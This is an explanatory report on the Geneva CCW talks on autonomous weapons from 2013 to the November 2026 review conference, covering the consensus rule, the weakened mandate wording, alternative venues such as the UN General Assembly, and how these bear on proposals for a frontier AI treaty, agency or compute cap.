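# From Geneva autonomous weapons diplomacy to calls for an international frontier AI agency

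## The Geneva weapons convention and the terms of AI treaty proposals

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Since 2014 its members have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once activated. Those talks had produced no treaty by the end of November 2026. After 2023, some organisations and officials with first-hand knowledge of the talks began to call for international rules on the most capable AI systems in general, whether or not militaries use them.

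### A framework and its protocols

The CCW is a short framework treaty of general provisions that bans no weapon by itself. States attach protocols to it, each with the rules for one kind of weapon. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, there are five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded ordnance left behind by wars. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 states parties as of March 2025.

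A state that joins the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) must accept at least two of its protocols and may decline the rest. Any party may propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary, then asks the other parties whether they want a conference on it. If a majority of them (at least eighteen) agree, the Secretary-General convenes one and invites all states. A protocol adopted by the conference enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and only for the states that accept it. Parties can also take up proposals at the review conferences they hold every five years.

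A majority is enough to open a conference, but Article 8 of the convention requires only that a text be adopted there "in the same manner as this Convention". Disarmament Insight (2011), an arms control blog, pointed out that the word "consensus" does not appear.

Elvira Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, recounts that delegates adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that this had set no rule for later conferences and that the parties could choose another procedure. The parties have nevertheless continued to decide by consensus. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) records the president's statement at that year's review conference that the parties had "proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had taken no decision by vote. The parties also wrote this custom into the 2023 mandate of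 the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. The mandate, reproduced in a United Nations (2025) document, was to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus".

Rosert wanted the parties to keep consensus as an aim and fall back on a two-thirds vote when it failed. On her reading, a simple majority could make that change because it concerns procedure. The obstacle is political, since governments that rely on the custom of consensus might well walk out if the others voted it away, and their presence is much of the forum's value. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), Ebo and Prizeman, two UN disarmament officials, credit consensus with keeping militarily significant states in the CCW but also blame it for the slow progress there.

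### One objection

Consensus requires less than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman define it as the absence of a formal objection, and a request for a vote counts as an objection. A delegation can disagree with much of a text, say so for the record and still let it pass.

The chair circulates a draft, delegations propose changes, often to single words, and the chair revises it repeatedly. At the end the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, brings down the gavel. Diplomats also use the word as a verb. In a United Nations transcript, one delegate to the expert group hopes to "gavel a report by consensus later tonight". If one delegation objects, the document fails unless the chair cuts or softens the passage. Much of the softening happens earlier, because delegates can usually guess who will object. In 2026 Belgium's delegation warned the expert group against a "consensus spree"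 of deleted paragraphs, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks.

The review conference of November 2026 weakened a proposal on autonomous weapons but did not reject it. Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Negotiators argued for hours over a few words and finished after four in the morning, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) describes the outcome as a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and later recommend whether it should be legally binding.

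A state can object to procedure as well as to weapons provisions. In November 2024 the parties held their annual meeting informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, which in practice meant campaigners. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) gives this account in a hostile tone, as Varella writes for one of the campaigning groups concerned.

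Deciding by consensus also makes it hard to tell how much opposition there is. Ebo and Prizeman observe, of another disarmament forum in Geneva that works by consensus, that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks it. A lone objector may be the only opponent, or others may share its objection without saying so. The difference matters for any lesson drawn from the CCW, because a different voting rule solves the problem if only one government objects, but a dozen well-armed governments that do not want the treaty will stay outside it under any rule.

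### The protocol on blinding lasers

The forum can still make law. In 1995 its parties adopted Protocol IV, which bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. It entered into force on 30 July 1998, and 111 states had accepted it by March 2025. UNODA cites it as an example of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it.

The drafters limited the ban to lasers built to blind, so armies could go on using lasers to measure distances and aim weapons. In *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), Natalie Nunn, a lawyer writing for West Point's Lieber Institute, treats this as a model for autonomous weapons. She favors identifying the effect that nobody should come to regard as normal, banning it early, and regulating the rest.

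Laura Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is less encouraged by the same history. She writes that the outright bans in the CCW's protocols mainly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest. The history of landmines supports her point, since armies had them in stock and wanted to keep them. The CCW's members tightened their mines protocol in 1996 but could not agree on a ban, so the governments that wanted one worked with non-governmental organisations to negotiate it outside the CCW, finishing in 1997 (the Ottawa process). Governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions did the same a decade later, through the Oslo process.

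Protocol IV came early, as Nunn stresses, but it also required the parties to give up little of military use, so this one success does little to show which factor mattered. Autonomous weapons look more like mines on both counts, since armies want them and, in the ICRC's judgement, already have them. Nunn acknowledges that waiting for consensus can mean settling for the least ambitious outcome that the most reluctant states will tolerate.

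### Autonomous weapons and the two tiers

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. What counts is the function. A drone whose pilot picks every target is not autonomous, however advanced it may be, and a weapon can be autonomous without any AI in it, as Anews explains in a guide to the debate: sensors and a stored description of the target will do. Users of such weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where", in the words of the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has long pressed governments to observe and extend the laws of war.)

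International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Whoever launches an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need their own rules and, if so, whether those rules should be binding.

Most of those who want new rules have settled on a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The CCW's mines protocol already works this way. It bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find and allows certain long-lived mines only inside fenced, marked and monitored areas. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a draft that the expert group's chair circulated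 in November 2024 would have forbidden the use of systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In Bruun's summary of the discussion, the regulated tier would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and would require training for the people in charge.

States have not agreed on what belongs in each tier, or on whether they must first define what they are regulating. India says they must, because otherwise nobody would know what the rules cover. Pakistan replies that autonomy is a capability that armies can add to existing weapons, and that the technology is still changing. Bruun agrees with Pakistan that a definition need not come first, because earlier treaties have prohibited functions, effects and particular uses as well as physically defined objects. She adds that rules for autonomous weapons would regulate how people make decisions,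 perhaps for the first time in arms control.

### Four venues

The CCW is one of several forums where governments could address weapons or AI. The four below differ in who can block a decision and how much force it has once made.

| Venue | Who takes part | How it decides | What a decision binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 states parties | Consensus: one formal objection stops a text | A protocol binds the states that accept it |
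| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions | Resolutions are generally recommendations |
| UN Security Council | 15 members, five of them permanent | Nine votes, with no veto by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States | Its decisions can bind all UN members |
| Invitation-only AI summits | Governments, and often companies, that the host invites | Each guest signs or declines | Nothing in law: the declarations are voluntary |

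A treaty blocked in one forum can be adopted in another. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Ebo and Prizeman discuss this case alongside the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, whose sponsors avoided consensus from the start. That treaty passed by 122 votes to 1, and no state with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations. Both votes opened a treaty for signature but placed no obligation on governments that stayed out.

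The Security Council can bind governments that object, unless the objecting government or an ally holds a veto. The United States and China, the two countries with the leading AI companies, both hold one. Summits avoid the veto because they require no more than a signature from any government.

### Frontier AI, and what people asked for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It overlaps little with autonomous weapons. A weapon may choose its targets with fairly simple image recognition, and a frontier model may spend its whole service life writing software and answering letters. The category also moves, because yesterday's best model drops out of it when better ones arrive, and a treaty could not simply list the models it covers. (Some proposals concern only superintelligence, AI that would substantially exceed human performance at nearly all cognitive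 tasks.)

Partly for that reason, many proposals use compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model, as a stand-in for capability. The usual measure for a training run is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, which can be estimated from how many chips the developer ran, how fast and for how long.

Compute also appeals to people who worry about how parties to an agreement would verify each other's compliance, because advanced chips and the data centres that house them are at least physical objects that inspectors could count. The 1980 text of the CCW has no provision for inspections. For autonomous weapons, it is hard to say what an inspector would examine, since the same drone can fly with or without a person approving each strike, and the difference may lie in the software. Anews notes that public information often leaves it unclear how much humans were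 involved in a given attack.

After 2023, people called for a treaty, an agency or a compute cap, three proposals that are easily confused. A treaty legally binds the states that join it, though its terms may be strict or nearly empty. An agency is an organisation with a staff and a budget, and those who call for one usually have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can set standards and carry out inspections. A compute cap prohibits anyone from training or running a model above a set amount of computation, whereas a compute threshold only gives developers who exceed it duties such as reporting. One treaty could set a cap and create an agency to enforce it, but two governments could also agree on a cap without creating an agency, and an agency that only published assessments would not restrict anyone.

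The CCW's problems affect these proposals to different degrees. Advocates of a broad treaty have to decide how to handle a government that objects. A cap offers a way around the dispute between India and Pakistan because a number can partly replace a definition, but only as long as it corresponds to the dangers people fear. An agency needs something to inspect. All of these proposals would apply to private companies with civilian customers, whereas the CCW deals with the conduct of war.

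The remaining question is who brought experience from the weapons talks to the debate on frontier AI, and what they concluded from it. Their careers are weak evidence, because a diplomat or campaigner can work on both for years without drawing lessons from one for the other, and a later reader can easily infer lessons they never drew. What these people wrote or said about the connection is better evidence.

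## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

### Informal meetings and eleven principles

In November 2013, the parties to the CCW agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting on autonomous weapons the following May, chaired by a French ambassador. He would report on the discussion under his own responsibility, so no delegation had to agree to anything. The parties held two more informal meetings, in 2015 and 2016, under a German chair.

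In December 2016, the CCW's review conference replaced the informal meetings with the Group of Governmental Experts. Its members are government delegations, and any party to the CCW may take part. Unlike the informal meetings, the group can adopt conclusions and recommendations, but only by consensus. Its first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because too many states had not paid their dues. Delegates met that November instead, chaired by Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador.

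Within a year, governments disagreed openly about where the talks should lead. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. In a paper submitted that spring, the United States had argued that autonomy could make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians, in which case a broad ban would do harm.

The parties could all agree on a list of guiding principles, ten in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. Under these, international humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review new weapons for legality and guard them against hackers and terrorists. They should also avoid hampering civilian research or describing the technology as if it were human. Most of the principles restate duties the parties already had,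 which is probably why they were adopted.

### The Review Conference of December 2021

The December 2021 review conference was the first at which supporters of a treaty had a serious chance to open negotiations. The ICRC, several non-governmental organisations and many governments wanted the parties to commit to new rules.

Sources at the talks told Reuters that Russia, India and the United States were among the governments that doubted the need for a new treaty. *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a report in the German magazine Stern, gives some of their reasons. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. The American delegation preferred a non-binding text, which it said would help clarify what international law requires and promote responsible behaviour. In the expert group earlier that month, it had suggested a voluntary code of conduct.

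The expert group met just before the conference to prepare recommendations but could not agree on any of substance, so the conference opened without an agreed draft. The governments that objected to a negotiating mandate could then block it without defeating a proposal in a vote or walking out. They only had to withhold their consent until everyone else settled for less.

The parties sent the issue back to the expert group for another year to consider proposals and develop possible measures by consensus. They again recognised the 2019 principles and declared that the CCW remained the right forum, though some attendees disagreed. According to Stern, the Swiss delegation complained that some countries had abused the consensus rule to block changes, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the conference a dead end.

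### The 2023 mandate and the rolling text

In November 2023 the parties gave the expert group a more definite job, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument that would be. It could be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a member of a South Korean peace organisation who attended the final session, describes the task as making the ingredients of a treaty rather than the treaty itself.

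The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group for the next three years and worked from what delegates called the rolling text. This was a single draft that he revised as the sessions went on, so that delegations could see how far they had come without any of them having adopted it. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states, which declared the text a good enough basis to start negotiating. By the following September 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of the 128. (The two numbers are not quite comparable, since the later one is a running tally kept by campaigners and the earlier one counts signatures to a joint statement.)

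The last session opened on 31 August 2026, and in den Bosch told delegates that they had thirty hours left. OhmyNews reports that they spent some of that time arguing over whether the text should say "the specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". Pakistan explained that if a profile such as "people in uniform carrying weapons" can count as a specific group, a machine that selects its own targets by that profile falls outside the definition and escapes the rules. (A farmer in a khaki shirt with a long tool over his shoulder might fit the same profile.) The ICRC, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh agreed with Pakistan, but the final text has "the specific group of targets".

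Delegates also disagreed over word order. The draft had "human judgment and control", and the United States wanted "control and human judgment". Egypt objected that putting control first might let a government claim to comply merely by fitting the machine with a safety device. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also wanted to keep judgment first, while the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and South Korea sided with the United States. The American order stayed in the text, but after pushing for days, Ireland and Norway won an extra sentence. Under it, people must use their judgment to work out what humanitarian law requires and then do it, however control is exercised. For instance, a commander might have to narrow the area in which a drone operates, or make sure that it can be stopped if civilians appear.

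According to these lists of allies, at least four well-armed governments sided with the United States on the order of the words, and China was on the other side. The dispute was therefore not between two holdouts and the rest of the world.

On the last day, the parties moved into a closed room and stayed until three in the morning. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the official date of adoption as 4 September. Burkhalter writes in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that the parties had at last agreed on a description of the weapons they were discussing and on some basic principles. The adopted report also affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. These restrictions add less than they appear to, because using a weapon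 that cannot comply with the law was already illegal.

According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others had by then cut the text's references to the design and development of the weapons, its mention of ethical considerations, and the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". They had also narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law, among other things. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still judged that enough was left to start negotiations.

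### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters arrived at the next review conference with two proposals. The seven states led by Brazil and Austria wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower version on 23 October, with fifteen days of negotiations each year in 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. These details come from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and his reports are partisan but by far the most detailed on the wording. He writes that the United States and Russia had made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

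In the week before the conference, two annual meetings on existing protocols, one on mines and booby traps and the other on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, explains that Russia had made its consent conditional on new limits for observers. They would be allowed to speak only in one slot at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner", and the slot would close if any party complained that an observer had broken these terms. Russia's main target was the European Union, which has observer status and had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" on what observers could say, and the United States, Panama and the United Kingdom also objected.

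On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the review conference's agenda in the same way. The Swiss president, Julien Thöni, sent delegations into informal consultations and was still looking for a solution six hours later, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. It may have, but it had just done the same at the meeting on mines, where no mandate on autonomous weapons was in prospect. The quarrel with the European Union seems to have been real, but it also suited Russia by using up formal meeting time and pushing much of the week's bargaining behind closed doors, where observers could not follow it.

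A clear majority backed Schialer's two-year plan early in the week, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. What happened to the wording after that appears in Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

| When | What the parties had in front of them |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
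| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that codifies existing law and adds rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

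On Thursday the competing words were in square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" came from the 2023 mandate, so whoever suggested it was proposing that the expert group continue the work it had done for three years. Friday's term, "framework protocol", puzzled people because the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached.

The concessions on Friday night came from supporters of a treaty, who hoped to win over Russia and the United States. By two in the morning they had already stopped trying to settle whether the result would be binding. Russia still refused, reportedly because of the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have told colleagues that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. This is hard for outsiders to check, and such a claim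 is useful to a diplomat because other delegates cannot dispute it.

The setting did not help, as technicians needed the assembly hall for the opening of the world chess championship and the delegates had to cram into a smaller room upstairs. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an aggregator's version of an AFP report, describes delegates crowding around the Russian representative during what was supposed to be a short break, and fifteen of them later whispering on a staircase.

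### Elements in 2023, an instrument in 2026

The new two-year mandate is a step forward from the 2023 mandate because the new group has to produce the instrument itself. The old group could finish its work by handing over a list of elements, as it did in September. Like the 2023 mandate, the new one leaves the legal status of the result open. It also omits the protocol, the word "negotiate" and any mention of prohibitions, all of which the majority wanted on Monday.

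Some of these losses matter less than others. A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a resolution sponsored by Russia that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. Unlike the Geneva mandate, however, that resolution named a convention as the goal. A mandate that leaves the goal open can also lead to a treaty. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and a year later it became a binding protocol. But the military powers were prepared to accept one then. In 2028 any party can still block one, because the new group also works by consensus.

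Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but admitted that it was not the binding instrument that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of 2026. She argued that the parties at least had a mandate to draw something up within two years and that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. She also regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention at a time of rising civilian casualties. Thöni was happier and said the result showed that multilateral diplomacy could still deliver, "even in today's deeply divided world", according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

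The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and regretted that the parties had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Nakamitsu was comparing the outcome with the mandate that had just run out and the real possibility of having no mandate at all. The ICRC judged it against what most of the parties had asked for and how fast the weapons are arriving. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which is close to both views. Nakamitsu has a fair case on the wording but a weaker one on the timing, because if one government refuses a protocol in 2028,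 the parties will have spent fifteen years on the subject without a binding rule.

### The objectors' case

The governments that resisted a treaty had reasons, and the other side's press releases seldom do them justice.

Opponents of a new treaty mainly argue that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, as everyone agreed in 2019. They say a new treaty would either repeat existing law, which is pointless, or forbid things that armies may lawfully do. The drafts of November 2026 reflect this argument, since under them the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only where necessary.

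They also want flexibility, because nobody yet knows what these weapons will be able to do, and a government that gives up an option early may find that its rivals have kept theirs. If the American argument about accuracy is right, a premature ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

The ICRC responds to the legal argument by saying that unpredictability makes the existing rules hard to follow. A commander who cannot foresee what the weapon will strike may be unable to judge whether the harm to civilians will be disproportionate, and the general rule does not define how much uncertainty is too much.

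The cuts of September 2026 also fit badly with the claim that existing law is enough. A commander, or later a court, would want to know about a weapon's predictability, reliability and traceability in order to decide whether its use was lawful. A government that cared only about applying existing law should have had little objection to mentioning them. Lawyers can reply that a list of technical qualities in an agreed text tends to become a list of new duties, but that is an argument for keeping one's options open. The wish for flexibility explains what the objectors did better than the argument they put first.

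### Consensus or the great powers

Many people who followed the talks blame the consensus rule for the deadlock. Shortly before the November conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that the years of stalemate were largely due to some states "weaponizing" the rule. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, blamed it for the outcome. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, makes the complaint most carefully. She thinks consensus in the CCW began as a goal and gradually became a requirement for any action, which gives great leverage to anyone willing to withhold agreement.

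Russia alone blocked the agenda of a conference of 128 states, while the United States and the United Kingdom both disagreed with its terms. A majority supported a protocol on Monday but had achieved nothing towards it by Saturday. On the last night, according to the AFP report carried by Head Topics, one diplomat said that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. If that is right, a vote would have produced a negotiating mandate.

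It is less clear how large the vote would have been. The seventy parties that Human Rights Watch counts make up 55 per cent of the membership, which is enough for a simple majority. The two-thirds majority that Rosert proposed as a fallback would require 86 votes if measured against all the parties. The "around 100" supporters in the Reuters report would be enough for that. The two counts presumably differ because some governments have committed themselves more firmly than others.

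The rival explanation is that the major military powers did not want a treaty and would have stayed out of any that other countries adopted by vote. The evidence includes an October vote in a General Assembly committee, where one country's objection cannot block a decision. Russia, the United States and Israel voted against a call for negotiations, and China abstained. They had held much the same positions in 2021, before most of the procedural battles. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia.

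Washington's position on the last night is the least clear. Løvold blames both powers, but in his own account Russia refused the two o'clock text. Another aggregator's summary, Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, reports that the Americans proposed five years of negotiations. The summary appeared before the talks ended and its headline was wrong, but if it is accurate about the proposal, the United States could accept the word "negotiate" as long as negotiations produced no result soon. It may also have been content to let Russia reject the text.

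If Russia alone had given way at two in the morning, the parties would have kept the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions in the mandate. The mandate would still have left the legal status open and required consensus at every later step. It would have been worth having, but it would not have been a treaty. The majority had made the larger concession earlier that night, when it gave up the protocol itself to keep both powers on board.

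The consensus rule explains why the parties have no mandate to negotiate a treaty, while the opposition of the major powers explains why a treaty adopted by majority vote would probably not bind the armies that people worry about most. If the CCW had decided by vote, it would likely have started negotiating a protocol in 2027, but Russia and the United States would likely not have joined it. Whether that counts as success depends on how much a treaty can influence governments that have not joined it. The landmine ban is the usual example of such influence, but it looks weaker now because, as Burkhalter notes, several countries have recently left it.

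Defenders of consensus argue that a forum that keeps the military powers involved may produce less, but whatever it produces has their assent. The sentence that Ireland and Norway won in September is a small example, because the United States did not block it. However, consensus also gives these powers control over the wording. They let the report pass only with the word order reversed and the references to predictability left out, and the next group will start from those terms.

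The majority's conduct is some evidence of how it values that trade. If Rosert is right that a simple majority of the parties could change the voting rule, the seventy that back negotiations have enough votes to do it. Instead, on the night of 20 November, they gave up one word after another. Meyer explained that some countries have the power and some have the majority, and that leaving the talks with nothing would be "terrible for the world".

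## Taking autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly

After the CCW's 2021 review conference ended without a negotiating mandate, campaigners began telling the pro-treaty majority in Geneva that it could write its treaty elsewhere. By November 2026, they had been saying this for four years. Groups of states had already bypassed a blocked forum to ban land mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have got as far as the UN General Assembly, where states have voted on the issue every autumn since 2023.

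### The argument for leaving

Bonnie Docherty, who teaches law at Harvard, made the case most fully in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). She found four faults in the CCW: its members lacked a common purpose, decided by consensus, and set no deadlines, and some repeatedly tried to exclude non-governmental organisations.

Many of her examples involve Russia. In March 2022, a few weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian delegation refused to let the expert group adopt its agenda, saying that sanctions kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The group lost two of its five days to this dispute and met informally behind closed doors for the other three. In July, Russia and India interrupted a campaigner to argue that civil society could not comment on a text under debate, but the chair let the speaker continue. The group also argued at length that week over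 how its report should describe the March meeting.

Delegates disagreed sharply about the weapons themselves. Russia said in July that autonomous weapons have the advantage of never panicking. Cuba answered that the human tendency to panic might be a good thing, and Panama objected that the forum should not be used to promote arms. Docherty concluded that nobody could reconcile these positions. She wanted willing states to negotiate elsewhere under rules that corrected each of the forum's faults. Participants would commit to the goal before joining, vote when they could not agree, work to a deadline, and admit campaigners and international organisations.

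Some governments that wanted a treaty told campaigners privately that they were uneasy about taking the issue to the General Assembly. States had just submitted three proposals to the CCW, and walking away from them might look like bad faith. Docherty replied that two of the three were not treaties. The United States and five partners had proposed a list of principles and good practices, and the United Kingdom had proposed a manual of existing law. She feared that either would make the weapons seem legitimate. The third was a legally binding protocol, but she thought it had no chance of being adopted. She also pointed out that the 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others.

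In 2023 the parties set a deadline of the end of 2026, and the expert group met it, but the review conference still opened no negotiations. The lack of deadlines was therefore probably the least important of the four faults she identified. She expected the CCW to produce a voluntary commitment at best, and by November 2026 it had produced nothing stronger. However, the text from which seventy parties now want to negotiate was developed there during the years when she wanted them to leave.

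### Land mines and cluster munitions

States first bypassed the CCW over land mines. In October 1996, after CCW members had tightened their mines protocol without agreeing on a ban, 75 governments met in Ottawa. Only those that had endorsed a draft declaration in favour of a ban could take part. When the meeting ended, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited them all to return at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, although negotiations on it had not yet begun.

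Canada and a core group that included Austria, Norway, Mexico and South Africa led the work on a landmine ban through conferences in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels. The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that had signed a declaration promising to conclude a ban by the end of the year could take full part, and others could attend as observers. Delegates adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 121 states signed it that December.

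Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over an area. Many of these fail to explode and then lie in the ground like mines. At the CCW's 2006 review conference, a few months after Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon, several states opposed negotiations on them, and on the last day Norway announced that it would start its own. The following February, 46 states agreed in Oslo to finish a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 states adopted one in Dublin on 30 May 2008. The core group wrote the drafts itself and revised them after each conference, so delegates never had to work through a text full of square brackets marking disputed wording.

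In both processes delegates could settle matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, but they never needed to. Docherty believes that the prospect of a vote kept everyone flexible. This is plausible, but the condition of entry may have helped as much, since a government that has signed a declaration in favour of a ban has little reason to obstruct one. The best evidence for her view comes from 1997, when US negotiators asked for a geographic exception, looser definitions and a slower entry into force. In the CCW they could have held up the treaty until they got these changes, but in Oslo the other delegations refused and finished the treaty, which the United States did not join.

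### Conferences under the General Assembly

The ban on nuclear weapons took a different route. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment, and 127 states signed a pledge at the last one. The General Assembly then set up a working group, and in 2016 it voted to convene a conference "to negotiate a legally binding instrument". The negotiations took four weeks, spread over the spring and summer of 2017.

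The voting rule did matter here, because the Netherlands opposed the final text and would have blocked it alone under consensus. Unlike in Ottawa and Oslo, states did not have to sign a pledge to take part, but those with nuclear weapons chose to stay away, which had much the same effect. Campaigners had less access than in Ottawa or Oslo, because delegates finished the text in closed meetings without them or the Red Cross.

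However, an Assembly mandate does not guarantee a vote. The Assembly called the conference that negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, but required it to work by consensus, as the United States had insisted. This allowed three states to block the treaty in March 2013. Its supporters then got it through the full Assembly in only a few days because the text was complete and the three objectors had almost no support. The United States voted in favour, while Russia and China abstained.

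At the end of 2026, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had a list of elements but no treaty text, and both the United States and Russia opposed them. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a closer precedent, but an awkward one for supporters because no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

### Votes in New York

Supporters took only part of Docherty's advice, looking for support outside the CCW while also staying in it. In October 2022, seventy states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022). More than thirty countries endorsed a communiqué at a Latin American and Caribbean meeting in February 2023, and fifteen states endorsed a Caribbean declaration that September, according to *Adoption of UN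 resolution marks a historic milestone* by SGI, a Buddhist organisation that helped to organise the Caribbean conference. Stop Killer Robots (2023) lists further conferences in the Netherlands, Luxembourg and the Philippines. The largest conference was in Vienna in April 2024, where Austria received delegations from more than 140 countries and closed with a chair's summary that states did not have to sign.

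These meetings somewhat resembled the run-up to the land mine treaty, but no foreign minister invited the participants back to sign a treaty. The sponsors took the subject to the General Assembly instead, because it decides by majority, as the Arms Control Association explains. The Assembly also includes more than sixty states that are not parties to the CCW.

Each resolution goes through two votes, first in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly. Press reports often confuse the two. The table gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions.

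| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 (1 November) | 152–4–11 (22 December) | Ask the Secretary-General for a report |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 (5 November) | 166–3–15 (2 December) | Hold informal consultations in New York |
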